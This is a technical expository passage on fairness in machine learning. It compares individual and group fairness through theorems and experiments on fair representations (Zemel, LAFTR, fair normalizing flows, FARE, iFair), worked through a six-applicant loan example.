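A bank that finds this change too large can move everyone only part of the way. Xu and Strohmer build on an earlier result that these partial moves form the Pareto frontier between squared change and disparity, so no other correction leaves less disparity for the same squared change. Disparity falls in proportion to the distance moved, while squared change grows with the square of that distance. Moving halfway therefore removes half the disparity with a quarter of the squared change needed for exact parity, which is a reason not to insist on exact parity.

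The smallest correction also preserves everyone's rank within their own group, so a vendor cannot use it to fill a quota with a group's weakest members. Xu and Strohmer describe this as fairness based on relative similarity, where people with similar positions in their own group should receive similar outcomes. Individual fairness uses absolute similarity, which compares positions in the whole population. The two applicants at 0.4 have the same position in the whole population but different positions in their own groups, and calculation cannot determine which comparison a lender should use.

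### Why the frontier fails the Lipschitz condition

Averaging by rank gives the two applicants at 0.4 different predictions, so it fails the Lipschitz condition. Xu and Strohmer's Theorem 3.1 extends this result to every point on the frontier except the original predictions. If the groups' distributions differ, the correction that loses the least accuracy has to treat the groups differently, so at least one original prediction becomes a different value in group A than in group B. A partial correction makes this difference smaller, but the difference disappears only when no predictions change.

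The theorem assumes that the correction gives an answer for every possible prediction in every group, including predictions that no current member of the group has. This matters when the groups' scores do not overlap. Suppose group A had scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and group B had 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Averaging by rank would give both groups 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65. Because no score appears in both groups, the Lipschitz condition can hold among these six people, and it does with a constant of 2. The worst case is between the best applicant in group B, who rises from 0.5 to 0.65, and the weakest in group A, who falls from 0.6 to 0.45. But if someone in group B with a score of 0.6 applied later, the condition would fail. Xu and Strohmer defend the assumption by arguing that a well-designed system should have an answer for everyone.

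Randomness helped Dwork and colleagues, but noise that averages to zero does not help here. Xu and Strohmer show that noise with the same distribution in both groups also fails, whatever its average. If two people from different groups had the same original prediction, such noise shifts their outcomes equally, so the distributions of those outcomes still differ. Giving the two people the same expected outcome would require noise with a different average in each group, which would undo the correction for them. A large amount of noise can blur the difference, but then qualifications hardly affect the outcome either.

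### How much correction the looser condition allows

The (ε, δ) form of individual fairness leaves room for some correction. Let S be the largest distance that the full correction moves any prediction. Two people who start within ε of each other and each move by at most S must end up within ε + 2S. The full correction therefore satisfies the condition if δ is at least ε + 2S. A correction that goes only a fraction t of the way moves nobody by more than tS, so it satisfies the condition if

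t ≤ (δ − ε) / (2S)

This is Theorem 4.1. For the six applicants, S is 0.1. If the bank accepts that similar applicants may end up 0.1 further apart than they started, the theorem guarantees the first half of the frontier. If it accepts 0.2, the theorem guarantees the whole frontier, including exact parity. If δ equals ε, the theorem doesn't guarantee any correction.

The theorem's guarantee cannot be strengthened without further assumptions, as the example of the six applicants shows. Under the full correction, the applicant at 0.4 in group A falls to 0.3 and the one at 0.6 in group B rises to 0.7. The gap between them grows from 0.2 to 0.4, which is exactly ε + 2S.

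Xu and Strohmer applied the theorem to two datasets, with linear regression and with a small neural network. They predicted the grades of 20,454 law students in the LSAC dataset, with white and non-white students as the groups. They also predicted crimes per 100,000 inhabitants for the 1,994 US communities in the CRIME dataset, grouped by whether more than 30 percent of residents are African American.

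For linear regression on LSAC, the largest shift was 0.959. Guaranteeing the first 30 percent of the frontier therefore requires letting predictions for similar students differ by about 0.58 (0.3 × 2 × 0.959) more than before. The allowance rises to about 1.15 for 60 percent of the frontier and about 1.92 for all of it. On CRIME, the largest shift for linear regression was 1.045. The neural networks had larger shifts, roughly 1.3 on LSAC and 1.4 on CRIME, so they need larger allowances for the same share of the frontier.

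These allowances are sufficient but may be far larger than necessary, and they do not measure how differently similar students were treated. Xu and Strohmer estimated each largest shift with a worst-case formula that combines the biggest change in a group's average with the most that any prediction in the sample could be stretched. Most students' predictions moved much less. For linear regression on LSAC, the reported loss from the full correction, 0.0739, implies a typical shift of at most about 0.27. Xu and Strohmer set the allowances at 30, 60 and 90 percent of 2S, and the shares of the frontier follow directly from those choices. The experiments do not include a count of similar students who ended up far apart, which would be a better measure of the harm to individuals.

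The linear regression on LSAC gives two students predictions that differ by at most 0.1265ε, where ε is the distance between their records. With 30 percent of the parity correction added, this bound becomes 0.1265ε + 0.58. For students with nearly identical records, almost all of the permitted difference therefore comes from the correction.

### Correcting the data before anyone predicts

A data producer has to correct people's records before any vendor makes a prediction. Xu and Strohmer prove a matching result for this case. If the encoder moves no record by more than S, two people whose original records are within ε of each other have representations within ε + 2S. If the vendor's model also gives outcomes within δ of each other to any two people whose representations are that close, the whole system satisfies (ε, δ) individual fairness.

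The vendor's model must therefore treat people alike over a larger distance than the fairness requirement specifies. If the encoder moves each record by up to 0.1, and the requirement covers people within 0.1 of each other, the model must give similar outcomes to people whose representations are up to 0.3 apart. If the model does this only up to 0.2, the producer can halve the maximum shift to 0.05 and accept a larger disparity.

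If the representation moves each record by at most S and the vendor's model satisfies the Lipschitz condition with constant K, two people with identical original records can still receive outcomes up to 2KS apart. The producer controls S and the vendor controls K, so neither can guarantee this bound alone. The bound applies only when the representation uses the same columns and scales as the original data, as in the method of McNamara and colleagues. When the representation consists of prototype probabilities, as in the method of Zemel and colleagues, the distance between a record and its representation has no meaning.

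### Five rules for the six applicants

The table compares five ways of setting the applicants' chances of a loan. The mean squared change is measured from the original scores.

| Rule | Mean squared change | Parity gap | Difference between the two people at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept by score | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Go halfway to the average by rank | 0.0025 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average by rank within group | 0.01 | 0 | 0.2 |
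| Ignore group; change 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Give everyone 0.5 | 0.037 | 0 | 0 |

The top three rules lie on Xu and Strohmer's frontier. In each, the parity gap and the difference between the two people at 0.4 add up to 0.2, so the bank can reduce one only by increasing the other by the same amount. This one-for-one tradeoff occurs because group B's scores are group A's scores shifted down. If the two groups' score distributions had different shapes, the tradeoff would not be exactly one-for-one.

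The bottom two rules satisfy both parity and the Lipschitz condition, but they change the predictions at least three times as much as averaging by rank. Benítez-Peña and colleagues summarise the theory as showing that, under common conditions, the two kinds of fairness are compatible only in trivial cases. The group-blind rule is a useful check on that summary because it is not a lottery and still separates applicants at 0.4 from applicants at 0.6, although it is not on the frontier. Xu and Strohmer prove a conflict between individual fairness and the most accurate forms of parity, so a bank that tolerates worse predictions has more room to satisfy both.

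The group-blind rule also puts the best applicant, at 0.8, behind those at 0.6, and something similar happens in large populations. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (Divol and Gaucher, 2024) studies rules that may not use the sensitive attribute. If the best group-blind predictions violate parity and every kind of record occurs in both groups, no group-blind rule can satisfy parity and also keep the members of each group in their original order. If one did, each corrected prediction would correspond to a single original prediction, the same one in both groups. Equal distributions after the correction would then imply equal distributions before it, which contradicts the assumption that the original predictions violate parity. A rule that uses the attribute can keep the order within each group, as averaging by rank does.

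Divol and Gaucher also work out the most accurate group-blind rule for two groups. It uses a person's original prediction and how much more common their record is in one group than in the other, so in effect it estimates which group they belong to. Two applicants who are equally likely to repay may have different chances of getting a loan because one has shopping habits typical of group B, even if those habits have nothing to do with repayment. The group-blind rule in the table treats applicants with equal scores equally only because the bank knows nothing else about them. With more information about each applicant, the most accurate group-blind rule can bring back the unequal treatment that hiding the attribute was meant to prevent.

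### Separate cut-offs for each group

So far the bank has adjusted people's chances gradually, but many decision-makers want a firm yes or no. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) considered all possible rules for making such decisions, including random ones, and looked for those on the Pareto frontier between the decision-maker's gain and a score for group fairness. Every rule on this frontier applies a cut-off to people's probability of success, and the cut-off can differ between groups.

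Under parity, a rule that maximizes the decision-maker's gain must use a cut-off within each group. If a rule accepts someone in group B and rejects a stronger candidate from the same group, swapping the two increases the gain without changing the group's acceptance rate. The result covers every technical method, so the same frontier limits an encoder, a specially trained model and a correction applied afterwards.

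If the bank must give each of the six applicants a definite answer and accept equally many from each group, it can earn at most 0.4, compared with 0.5 without parity. It can earn this by accepting the top two in each group, which means a cut-off of 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B. The applicant at 0.4 in group A is then rejected, while the one in group B is accepted. Accepting only the best applicant in each group earns the same, but then the applicant at 0.6 in group A is rejected and the one in group B is accepted. Either way, two equal applicants have chances of acceptance that differ by 1, the largest possible difference, compared with 0.2 under averaging by rank.

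A representation can hide the different cut-offs for the two groups without removing them. If the producer replaces each score with the average of the two groups' scores at the same rank, the codes are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 in both groups. A vendor who accepts everyone with a code of 0.5 or more uses a single cut-off and never sees the sensitive attribute. On the original scores, however, the cut-off is still 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B.

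Wilms and Heitz found the same pattern in a model trained on Adult without the sensitive attribute. When the model came close to parity, with a gap of 0.05, its decisions approximated separate cut-offs for the two groups, though the cut-offs were not sharp. They call this a single anecdotal observation but expect other methods that search for the best trade-off to behave the same way. If those methods do, a legal ban on group-specific cut-offs would be hard to enforce by checking which columns a model uses.

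With parity as the fairness score, the cut-offs always favour people with higher probabilities. Other scores can reverse this. Wilms and Heitz describe a treatment that saves patients who have a disease and harms those who do not, with fairness measured by the difference between the groups' average benefit. In their invented population, when the difference must be below 0.18, the best rule for the decision-maker treats the members of one group who are *least* likely to be ill and refuses those most likely to be ill. This narrows the gap by making the better-off group worse off. The rule refuses people who have a stronger claim to treatment than those it treats, so it violates relative similarity as well as absolute similarity.

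Favier and Calders use the term cherry-picking for choosing a weaker candidate over a stronger one from the same group. They imagine a college whose model is less precise for men, meaning that a larger share of the men it admits drop out. The college could equalise precision by admitting more women who narrowly missed the cut-off, many of whom would do well. It could also do so with fewer extra places by admitting a few women who are almost certain to drop out. Favier and Calders prove that for a wide range of group criteria, a model that maximises performance under the constraint may have to cherry-pick, even without malice. Parity is one exception when the decision-maker values each success and pays a fixed cost for each acceptance, as the bank does.

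Read literally, their definition also rules out some of the lotteries that individual fairness relies on. If the bank draws separately for each applicant, someone with a score of 0.4 may get a loan while someone in the same group with a score of 0.6 does not. The bank can avoid this by drawing one random cut-off between 0 and 1 and accepting everyone whose score is above it. Each applicant's chance of a loan still equals their score, but no one is rejected while an applicant with a lower score is accepted.

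## What happens to individuals when a representation is made to hide group membership?

Designers of fair encoders have mostly tried to hide group membership and hoped that this would not harm individuals. Zemel and colleagues set this pattern in 2013 with a method they presented as achieving both group and individual fairness. Most later designers dropped individual fairness as an aim and focused on hiding group membership more thoroughly.

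### Sharing people out among prototypes

The method places K prototypes, v₁ to v_K, among the people's records. Each prototype is an invented record with the same columns as a real one. Every person belongs partly to every prototype, and mostly to the nearest ones. Person x's share of prototype k is

zₖ(x) = exp(−d(x, vₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(x, vⱼ))

where d is a distance. The shares add up to 1, and the list of K shares is the person's representation. The formula works for any record, so the encoder also covers people who apply later, a problem that Dwork and colleagues had left open.

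Each prototype also has a number wₖ between 0 and 1, the chance of a favourable decision that goes with it. A person's prediction is the average of these chances, weighted by the person's shares: ŷ = Σₖ zₖ(x) · wₖ. Training looks for the prototypes, distance weights and chances that minimize

total loss = a · parity loss + b · reconstruction loss + c · prediction loss

where the producer chooses a, b and c, and

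- parity loss = Σₖ |average of zₖ in group A − average of zₖ in group B|
- reconstruction loss = Σₙ ‖xₙ − x̂ₙ‖², with x̂ₙ = Σₖ zₖ(xₙ) · vₖ
- prediction loss = −Σₙ [yₙ log ŷₙ + (1 − yₙ) log(1 − ŷₙ)]

The reconstruction x̂ₙ approximates person n's record as an average of the prototypes, weighted by the shares. The prediction loss is the usual penalty for predicted probabilities far from the true labels yₙ.

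Parity follows from the first term if the vendor is linear, meaning that its prediction is a weighted sum of the shares. A group's average prediction is then Σₖ (average of zₖ in the group) · wₖ, where wₖ is the chance the vendor attaches to prototype k. If the parity loss is zero, the two groups have the same average shares and therefore the same average prediction, whatever the values of wₖ. If the parity loss is above zero, the gap between the groups' average predictions is at most half the loss.

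### A case with two prototypes

For the six loan applicants, we place one prototype at a score of 0 and the other at 0.4. We define distance as the squared difference in scores times a weight of 2.5. The applicant in group A with a score of 0.4 is then at a distance of 0 from the upper prototype and 2.5 × 0.4² = 0.4 from the lower one. This applicant's share of the upper prototype is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4)), or 0.60.

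With the same weight for everyone, the average share of the upper prototype is 0.69 in group A and 0.60 in group B, so a linear vendor can produce a parity gap of 0.09. The gap disappears only when the weight is zero or the prototypes coincide, and then everyone has the same representation. Otherwise, one prototype's share rises with the score, so its average is higher in group A, whose scores are group B's shifted up by 0.2.

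Zemel and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each group its own distance weights. The table shows the shares of the upper prototype when group B's weight is 5.5 and group A's stays at 2.5.

| Score | Share in group A | Share in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | – | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | – |
| Average | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The averages now agree to within 0.001, so a vendor using a linear model has almost no parity gap. But the two applicants at 0.4 have different codes, and so do the two at 0.6. Group B's applicant at 0.4 even has a larger share of the upper prototype than group A's applicant at 0.6.

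Parity is also fragile because it can fail when a vendor applies a cut-off, which is not a linear function of the shares. Accepting everyone with an upper share above 0.70 admits one out of three applicants from group A and two out of three from group B. The producer could prevent this by using each person's shares as probabilities to draw one prototype at random and releasing only that prototype, much as Dwork and colleagues do with their categories. However, Zemel and colleagues used the shares themselves when they tested their representation on a second task.

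### What the 2013 tests found

Zemel and colleagues tested the method on German Credit, grouped by age, and on 45,222 people from Adult, grouped by sex. They also tested it on the records of 147,473 patients from Heritage Health, grouped by whether they were over 65. The task there was to predict whether a patient would spend any time in hospital in a given year.

They compared the method with ordinary logistic regression, a version that penalizes prejudice, and "fair naive Bayes", which changes some training labels until both groups have equal rates of positive labels. Their method reached very low parity gaps on all three datasets and kept fairly high accuracy. Fair naive Bayes did well on Adult but much worse on the larger Heritage Health data.

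On Adult, the average share of any one prototype differed between men and women by at most 0.0027. The parity gap can be larger than this because a vendor can add up the differences over several prototypes. With ten prototypes, a linear vendor's gap could reach 0.0135, which is still very small. Zemel and colleagues also trained a linear predictor to guess the sensitive attribute from the shares. It came much closer to a coin flip than one trained on the raw records, although a more powerful predictor might have guessed more accurately.

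To test whether the representation would also work for a second vendor, they removed age from the Adult records, trained the encoder to predict income while hiding sex, and then used the representation to predict age. Accuracy was less than 7 percent lower than that of a linear predictor trained on the raw records, and the parity gap was more than 97 percent smaller.

The evidence about individuals comes from the consistency score, yNN. The method scored higher than all three competitors on every dataset, and Zemel and colleagues thought the reconstruction term probably explained this. They published the scores only as a bar chart, and their printed formula adds up the neighbours' predictions instead of averaging them. They also chose the version of each model with the smallest parity gap. Giving everyone similar predictions can shrink that gap, and it also raises consistency. The comparison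 therefore can't show how much of the method's advantage came from treating similar people alike rather than from making everyone's predictions similar.

### Does anything in the method protect individuals?

None of the three loss terms compares one person with another, but McNamara and colleagues say the objective includes a term for individual fairness, presumably the reconstruction loss. For individual fairness, Zemel and colleagues rely on that term and on the smoothness of the assignment.

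Smoothness helps within a group, because people with nearby records have similar shares. How similar depends on the distance weights, which the objective does not limit. With a weight of 100 in the two-prototype example, applicants at 0.19 and 0.21 would have upper shares of 0.31 and 0.69. As the weight grows, the soft assignment approaches a hard cut-off.

Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee individual fairness. If the producer can rebuild records accurately from their codes, people with the same code must have similar records, but individual fairness requires people with similar records to have similar codes. Suppose there are prototypes at 0, 0.5 and 1, and two applicants from different groups both score 0.5. With a weight of 1, the first applicant's shares are 0.30, 0.39 and 0.30. With a weight of 20, the second applicant's shares are 0.01, 0.99 and 0.01. Both mixtures rebuild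 the score of 0.5 exactly, but a vendor who accepts people with probability equal to their share of the middle prototype would give the first applicant a 39 percent chance and the second a 99 percent chance.

Zemel and colleagues also gave the reconstruction term a weight of only 0.01, while trying weights from 0.1 to 10 for the other two terms. The reconstruction and prediction losses are both sums over everyone in the data, so a unit of reconstruction error counted between 1/10 and 1/1,000 as much as a unit of prediction loss. The parity loss is not a sum over people, so its weight can't be compared in this way, and we can't tell from the 0.01 alone how much influence reconstruction had.

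The separate distance weights harm individual fairness most, because they let two people from different groups have different codes even when their records are identical. Zemel and colleagues introduced these weights so that an encoder could weigh the same attribute differently for each group. They suggest that good grades in economics may predict success at university in one community, while excellence in sports may predict it in another. On the Adult dataset, the weight that differed most between the sexes was the one for never having married, which counted more among women.

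Whether this is unfair depends on the similarity measure. If never having married predicts income differently for men and women, then a never-married man and woman with otherwise identical records may not be similar for the task. But the encoder learns these weights partly to reduce the parity loss, as in the two-prototype example, so different weights for men and women aren't evidence of a real difference between the groups. Lahoti and colleagues later used the method as a baseline for an encoder that drops the group goal.

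### Training against an adversary

Prototypes are a restrictive kind of code, and equal averages protect only against linear vendors. Later researchers turned to neural networks, which can produce richer codes, and looked for stronger ways to hide the group. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018), the encoder trains against an adversary, a second network that tries to guess each person's group from the code. The method is known as LAFTR. Its loss has the same shape as before, with the adversary's score in place of the parity loss:

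total loss = a · adversary's score + b · reconstruction loss + c · prediction loss

For parity, the adversary's score is 1 minus the sum of its error rates in the two groups. Training alternates between two steps. The first updates the encoder and the reconstruction and prediction networks to lower the total loss, and the second updates the adversary to raise its score.

For the best possible adversary, this score equals 1 − 2e, the limit that McNamara and colleagues put on any vendor's parity gap. The limit holds because a vendor's decisions can be used as guesses about group membership. If the vendor accepts group A more often than group B, the guess is "group A" for everyone accepted and "group B" for everyone rejected. The score of these guesses is exactly the vendor's parity gap, and the best possible adversary scores at least as well.

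Madras and colleagues tested the encoder on Heritage Health, where it had to hide whether patients were over 70. They then used its codes to train new predictors for ten tasks the encoder had not seen. Each task was to predict whether a patient had claimed for a particular group of conditions. They measured the equalized odds gap, which adds the groups' difference in false positive rates to their difference in false negative rates. LAFTR had the smallest gap on seven of the ten tasks. Averaged over all ten, its gap was about 20 percent smaller than that of a predictor trained on the raw data.

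All the fairness measures in these experiments concern groups. The reconstruction term, which Zemel and colleagues had hoped would help preserve fairness to individuals, had a weight of zero in the Adult experiments. It was used on Heritage Health, where it kept information that new tasks might need.

Even a perfect reconstruction would not protect individuals here, because the decoder, the network that reconstructs the record, also receives the person's group. Suppose the encoder replaces each of the six applicants' scores with the average of the two groups' scores at that rank, so that the codes are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 in both groups. The decoder can recover every original score by adding 0.1 in group A and subtracting 0.1 in group B. The adversary can do no better than chance at guessing the group from the codes, yet the two applicants who both scored 0.4 have different codes, 0.3 and 0.5.

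The guarantee for groups holds only if the adversary is the best possible one, which training may not find. In *Fair Normalizing Flows*, Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021) attacked the codes of three adversarial encoders trained on the Adult dataset to hide sex. They attacked LAFTR, which had been trained against an adversary with a single layer of 8 neurons, using a network with three layers of 200 neurons each. For the other two encoders, they processed the codes before training a new adversary.

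| Encoder | Accuracy in predicting income | Accuracy of an adversary of the kind used in training | Accuracy of the new adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAFTR | 86.1% | 72.1% | 84.6% |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 85.9% | 50.0% | 85.2% |
| Adversarial Forgetting | 86.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% |

The adversary trained with MaxEnt-ARL identified a person's sex no better than chance, but a new adversary identified it correctly 85 percent of the time. A producer who relies on such an encoder may change individuals' codes and still leave a vendor able to tell the groups apart.

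### Matching the distributions directly

In 2015, Louizos and colleagues introduced the variational fair autoencoder, which measures how far apart the two groups' codes are instead of using an adversary. An autoencoder is a pair of networks, one that compresses a record into a code and one that rebuilds the record from the code. A variational autoencoder maps each record to a probability distribution over codes.

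Ren and MacKay (2019), in *CSC 411 Lecture 23*, explain how this encoder hides the group. Training keeps the maximum mean discrepancy between the groups small:

MMD = ‖average of ψ(z) in group A − average of ψ(z) in group B‖²

Here ψ turns each code into a list of features, and the choice of ψ determines what the measure can detect. If ψ(z) is z, the measure compares only averages, and the two groups in the two-prototype table look practically identical. Adding z² exposes a difference, because the average squared share is 0.475 in group A and 0.493 in group B. Some choices of ψ amount to an unlimited list of features, and with these the measure is zero only if the two distributions are the same. If it is zero, parity would hold for every vendor, including one who uses cut-offs.

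The results that Ren and MacKay reproduce from Louizos and colleagues measure how well a predictor can guess the sensitive attribute, the size of the group gap and the accuracy of the predictions. According to the lecture, work on fair representations was "geared towards group fairness". Matching distributions also does not determine which member of group A gets the same code as which member of group B. For the six applicants, group B could receive the codes 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 in ascending or descending order of score, and the discrepancy would be zero either way. Only the reconstruction and prediction terms can favor one order over another.

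### Encoders with a provable limit

Because attacks on adversarial encoders succeeded, researchers looked for codes that limit the parity gap to a value the producer can compute. Balunović and colleagues use a separate normalizing flow for each group. A normalizing flow is a neural network that can run backwards, so each code leads back to exactly one record. If the producer knows how common each record is in a group, a standard formula gives how common each code is in that group. The best adversary guesses, for each code, the group in which that code is more common. Its accuracy is (1 + Δ) / 2, where Δ is the total variation distance between the groups' codes, and no vendor's parity gap can exceed Δ.

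On the Heritage Health data, the flows cut a classifier's parity gap from 0.39 to 0.08 while accuracy fell by 3.9 percent. On Adult, the proven limit on any adversary's accuracy was 61.1 percent, and the adversary Balunović and colleagues trained reached 59.6 percent. Income predictions were 84.4 percent accurate. The limit depends on estimates of how common each record is. If those estimates are wrong, the true limit is higher, and Balunović and colleagues acknowledge that the size of this error is often impractical to calculate.

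For data made up of categories, such as Adult after they had divided its numerical columns into bands, they prove which encoder brings the groups' codes closest together. It ranks the possible records by how common they are in each group and gives the same code to records of equal rank. Suppose the only column is income, with these shares:

| Income | Share of group A | Share of group B | Matching record in group A for members of group B |
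|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 50% | High |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | Medium |
| High | 50% | 20% | Low |

The codes have identical distributions in the two groups, so every vendor satisfies parity. But group B's richest members share a code with group A's poorest. A bank that lends to everyone with the "high" code from group A would accept the rich in group A and the poor in group B. Averaging by rank at least preserves the order within each group, whereas this encoder reverses it in group B.

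Balunović and colleagues recognise that such pairings can ruin accuracy, so they add a second encoder that separates people by predicted label and then pairs records within each part. The method picks one of the two encoders at random, with a chosen probability. This keeps most of the likely repayers from being paired with likely defaulters. Within each part, the pairing still depends on how common the records are, not on how similar they are.

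In one experiment on individuals, Balunović and colleagues ran their flows backwards to work out what rejected law school applicants would have needed to be accepted. On average, non-white applicants needed 4.2 more points on the admission test and a grade average 0.7 higher, while white applicants needed 7.7 more points and a grade average 0.6 higher. These are averages over different sets of rejected people, so we can't tell from them whether two applicants with the same record received the same decision.

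*FARE* replaces the flows with a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of questions, such as whether they are over 24. Everyone in the same leaf gets the same code. *FARE* grows the tree by choosing questions that separate favourable from unfavourable labels but keep the groups mixed. One tree trained on US census data had only six codes, one of which went to everyone over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science.

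With so few codes, the producer can count how many members of each group have each one. The most hostile vendor would accept exactly the codes that are more common in group A, so the differences for these codes add up to the largest possible gap. The producer then raises this figure to allow for chance variation in the sample, which gives a limit that holds for any vendor with 95 percent confidence. In one test on health data, an ordinary vendor had a gap of 0.262 and the certified limit was 0.391. Twenty-four other classifiers, half of them trained to discriminate as much as possible, also had gaps below the limit.

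Unlike the flows, the tree always gives the same code to two people who differ only in group membership, as long as it cannot split on that column. The two applicants at 0.4 would then get the same code. The tree's sharp boundaries create another problem, since a manager with a degree may get a new code on turning 25. *FARE* mentions individual fairness as a separate notion, but its main experiments report only accuracy and group gaps.

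Even the group results depended on the task. In 2024, Pouget and colleagues retested the tree, the flows and three other encoders on tasks the producer had not anticipated. All five did reasonably well on tasks closely related to the one used in training and got worse as the tasks became less related. On some health tasks, their parity gaps were larger than those of a classifier trained on the raw data with no attention to fairness. A certificate limiting the gap to 0.39 would not rule this out, because the classifiers trained on raw health data had gaps between 0.17 and 0.39, depending on the task, and a vendor could exceed the smaller ones while staying within the limit.

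Pouget and colleagues also built a version of the tree designed to put similar records in the same leaf, regardless of the task. It did better on unrelated tasks and worse on closely related ones. They allowed this version up to 12,800 leaves, but the certificate generally cannot be computed for more than 200. A producer who uses more detailed codes to describe people can therefore lose the guarantee about groups. The retest measured only parity and accuracy, so it does not show whether similar people fared more alike under the new tree.

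### How far the encoder moves people

In 2017, McNamara and colleagues worked out what the producer of a representation can guarantee about individuals. Their result applies when the representation keeps the original columns, so that a person's record x and code f(x) are points in the same space and d(x, f(x)) is how far the encoder moves that person's record.

They start with a vendor's rule that satisfies the Lipschitz condition on the original records, with L = 1. Suppose the encoder moves no more than a fraction δ of people further than ε. If the vendor applies the same rule to the codes, then for at least 1 − 2δ of all randomly chosen pairs of people,

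|M(f(x)) − M(f(y))| ≤ d(x, y) + 2ε

The proof takes two steps. For two people chosen at random, the probability that the encoder moves at least one of their records too far is at most 2δ. If it moves neither too far, each person's outcome differs by at most ε from the outcome on their original record, so the difference between the two outcomes grows by at most 2ε.

Xu and Strohmer's later bound also contains twice the distance moved, but it uses the largest distance that any record moves. McNamara and colleagues let the encoder move a few records a long way and limit the share of pairs this can affect. If 5 percent of records move by more than 0.1, at most 10 percent of pairs can have outcomes more than 0.2 further apart than the condition allows.

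Averaging by rank moves each of the six applicants by 0.1. With ε = 0.1, the fraction δ is zero, and the theorem guarantees that the difference between any two applicants' outcomes exceeds the distance between them by at most 0.2. The two applicants at 0.4 reach this limit exactly. With ε = 0.05, the theorem gives no guarantee because everyone has moved by more than ε.

The guarantee about random pairs can be weak for the pairs that matter most, similar people from different groups. Two people chosen at random from a large population are seldom alike. If one pair in a thousand consists of near-identical people from different groups, a guarantee that covers 90 percent of pairs might not cover any of them. The result also doesn't apply to a vendor who uses a sharp cut-off, because that rule already violates the Lipschitz condition on the original records.

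The producer can calculate the average distance moved without knowing the task or the true labels. Limiting this distance closes the loophole in LAFTR's reconstruction term, because the representation itself must stay close to the record and a decoder can't use the person's group to undo a shift. *Learning Provably Useful Representations, with Applications to Fairness* (McNamara, 2019) shows that the average distance also limits the "cost of mistrust", which is how much worse the best available compromise between accuracy and parity becomes when the vendor receives only the representation instead of being trusted with the original data. The bound requires that the chances of a favourable label and of belonging to a given group both change gradually as the record changes.

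Keeping both costs low therefore requires small moves, while hiding the group requires larger ones. McNamara and colleagues trained a neural network to hide sex in the Adult data and whether defendants were African American in the COMPAS data. They used Euclidean distance as the similarity measure and counted a move as large if it exceeded a tenth of the average length of the record vectors. As they put more emphasis on hiding the group, the largest parity gap that a vendor could achieve fell and the share of people with large moves rose. They described this as a trade-off between group and individual fairness.

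The experiment measured how far records moved, not how differently vendors treated similar people. Large moves don't always lead to different treatment. For example, an encoder that adds 0.3 to every applicant's score moves everyone a long way but leaves the distances between them unchanged. The rising share of large moves shows that the producer's promise to individuals was getting weaker, but the actual harm may have grown more slowly or not at all. Prediction errors rose only slightly over the same range, especially on Adult, so a bank that checked only accuracy would hardly have noticed how far the encoder had moved its applicants.

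## What happens to groups when a representation is built to treat similar people alike?

An encoder that hides group membership can give similar people different representations. Lahoti and colleagues designed iFair to give similar people similar representations, with no term for group parity. Groups may still benefit, because a vendor has less information to discriminate with when the codes omit sex or race, but how much they benefit depends largely on who counts as similar.

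### How iFair preserves distances

iFair reuses the prototypes of Zemel and colleagues, and each person again belongs mostly to the nearest ones. But the representation is now the mixture of prototypes, not the list of shares:

x̃ = Σₖ uₖ(x) · vₖ

Here vₖ is prototype k and uₖ(x) is its share in person x's code, so the code has the same columns as the original record. iFair uses the same column weights for everyone, whereas Zemel and colleagues gave each group its own. The producer must list the sensitive columns but does not have to name a protected group or know what the vendor will predict.

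Training looks for the prototypes and weights that minimize

λ · Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̃ᵢ‖² + μ · Σᵢⱼ (d(x̃ᵢ, x̃ⱼ) − d(xᵢ\*, xⱼ\*))²

where x\* is the record without its sensitive columns, and the producer chooses λ and μ. The first sum keeps the code close to the record. The second penalizes every pair whose codes are closer together or further apart than their records. If two people differ only in sex, the distance between their x\* records is zero, so any difference between their codes adds to the loss.

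If the loan example has one prototype at a score of 0 and another at 1, a weight of 1 on the score turns the scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 into codes of 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65. If the bank accepts each applicant with a probability equal to their code, the parity gap is about 0.10, half the original gap. With a weight of 4, the codes are 0.23, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.77, and the gap is 0.18. The two applicants at 0.4 share a code with either weight. The weight of 4 lowers both parts of the loss because the codes match the scores and their distances more closely, but a closer match also preserves more of the original gap.

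The earth mover's distance between two groups, which limits a Lipschitz vendor's parity gap, is the smallest average distance that one group's distribution must be moved to match the other's. If the distance between any two codes is within ε of the distance between their records, encoding changes the average for every way of moving the distribution by at most ε. The earth mover's distance therefore also changes by at most ε, so groups that differ in income or schooling stay apart in the codes.

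### The case against building parity in

Lahoti and colleagues deliberately left parity out. They argue that the method of Zemel and colleagues loses accuracy because it has to balance prediction, reconstruction and parity, which can't all be reconciled. A parity term also ties the representation to one protected group chosen in advance, although the disadvantaged group may be women in one job search and men in another. For some tasks, such as judging creditworthiness, Lahoti and colleagues consider parity neither feasible nor desirable. Where the law requires parity, a vendor can adjust the decisions afterwards.

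The first test compared iFair with the older method on 100 invented people with two ordinary attributes. It assigned people to a protected group in three ways: at random, by one attribute, or by the other. iFair's codes hardly changed between the versions, while the older method's changed a lot. iFair also did better on accuracy and consistency, and worse only on parity.

### Classification tests

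On real data, Lahoti and colleagues trained a logistic regression on each representation. The table shows the versions with the best balance between consistency and AUC. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with a positive label gets a higher score than one with a negative label, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The iFair rows show a variant that starts training with almost no weight on the sensitive columns.

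| Dataset | Representation | Accuracy | AUC | Consistency | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Original data | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| COMPAS | Zemel and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| COMPAS | iFair | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| Adult | Original data | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
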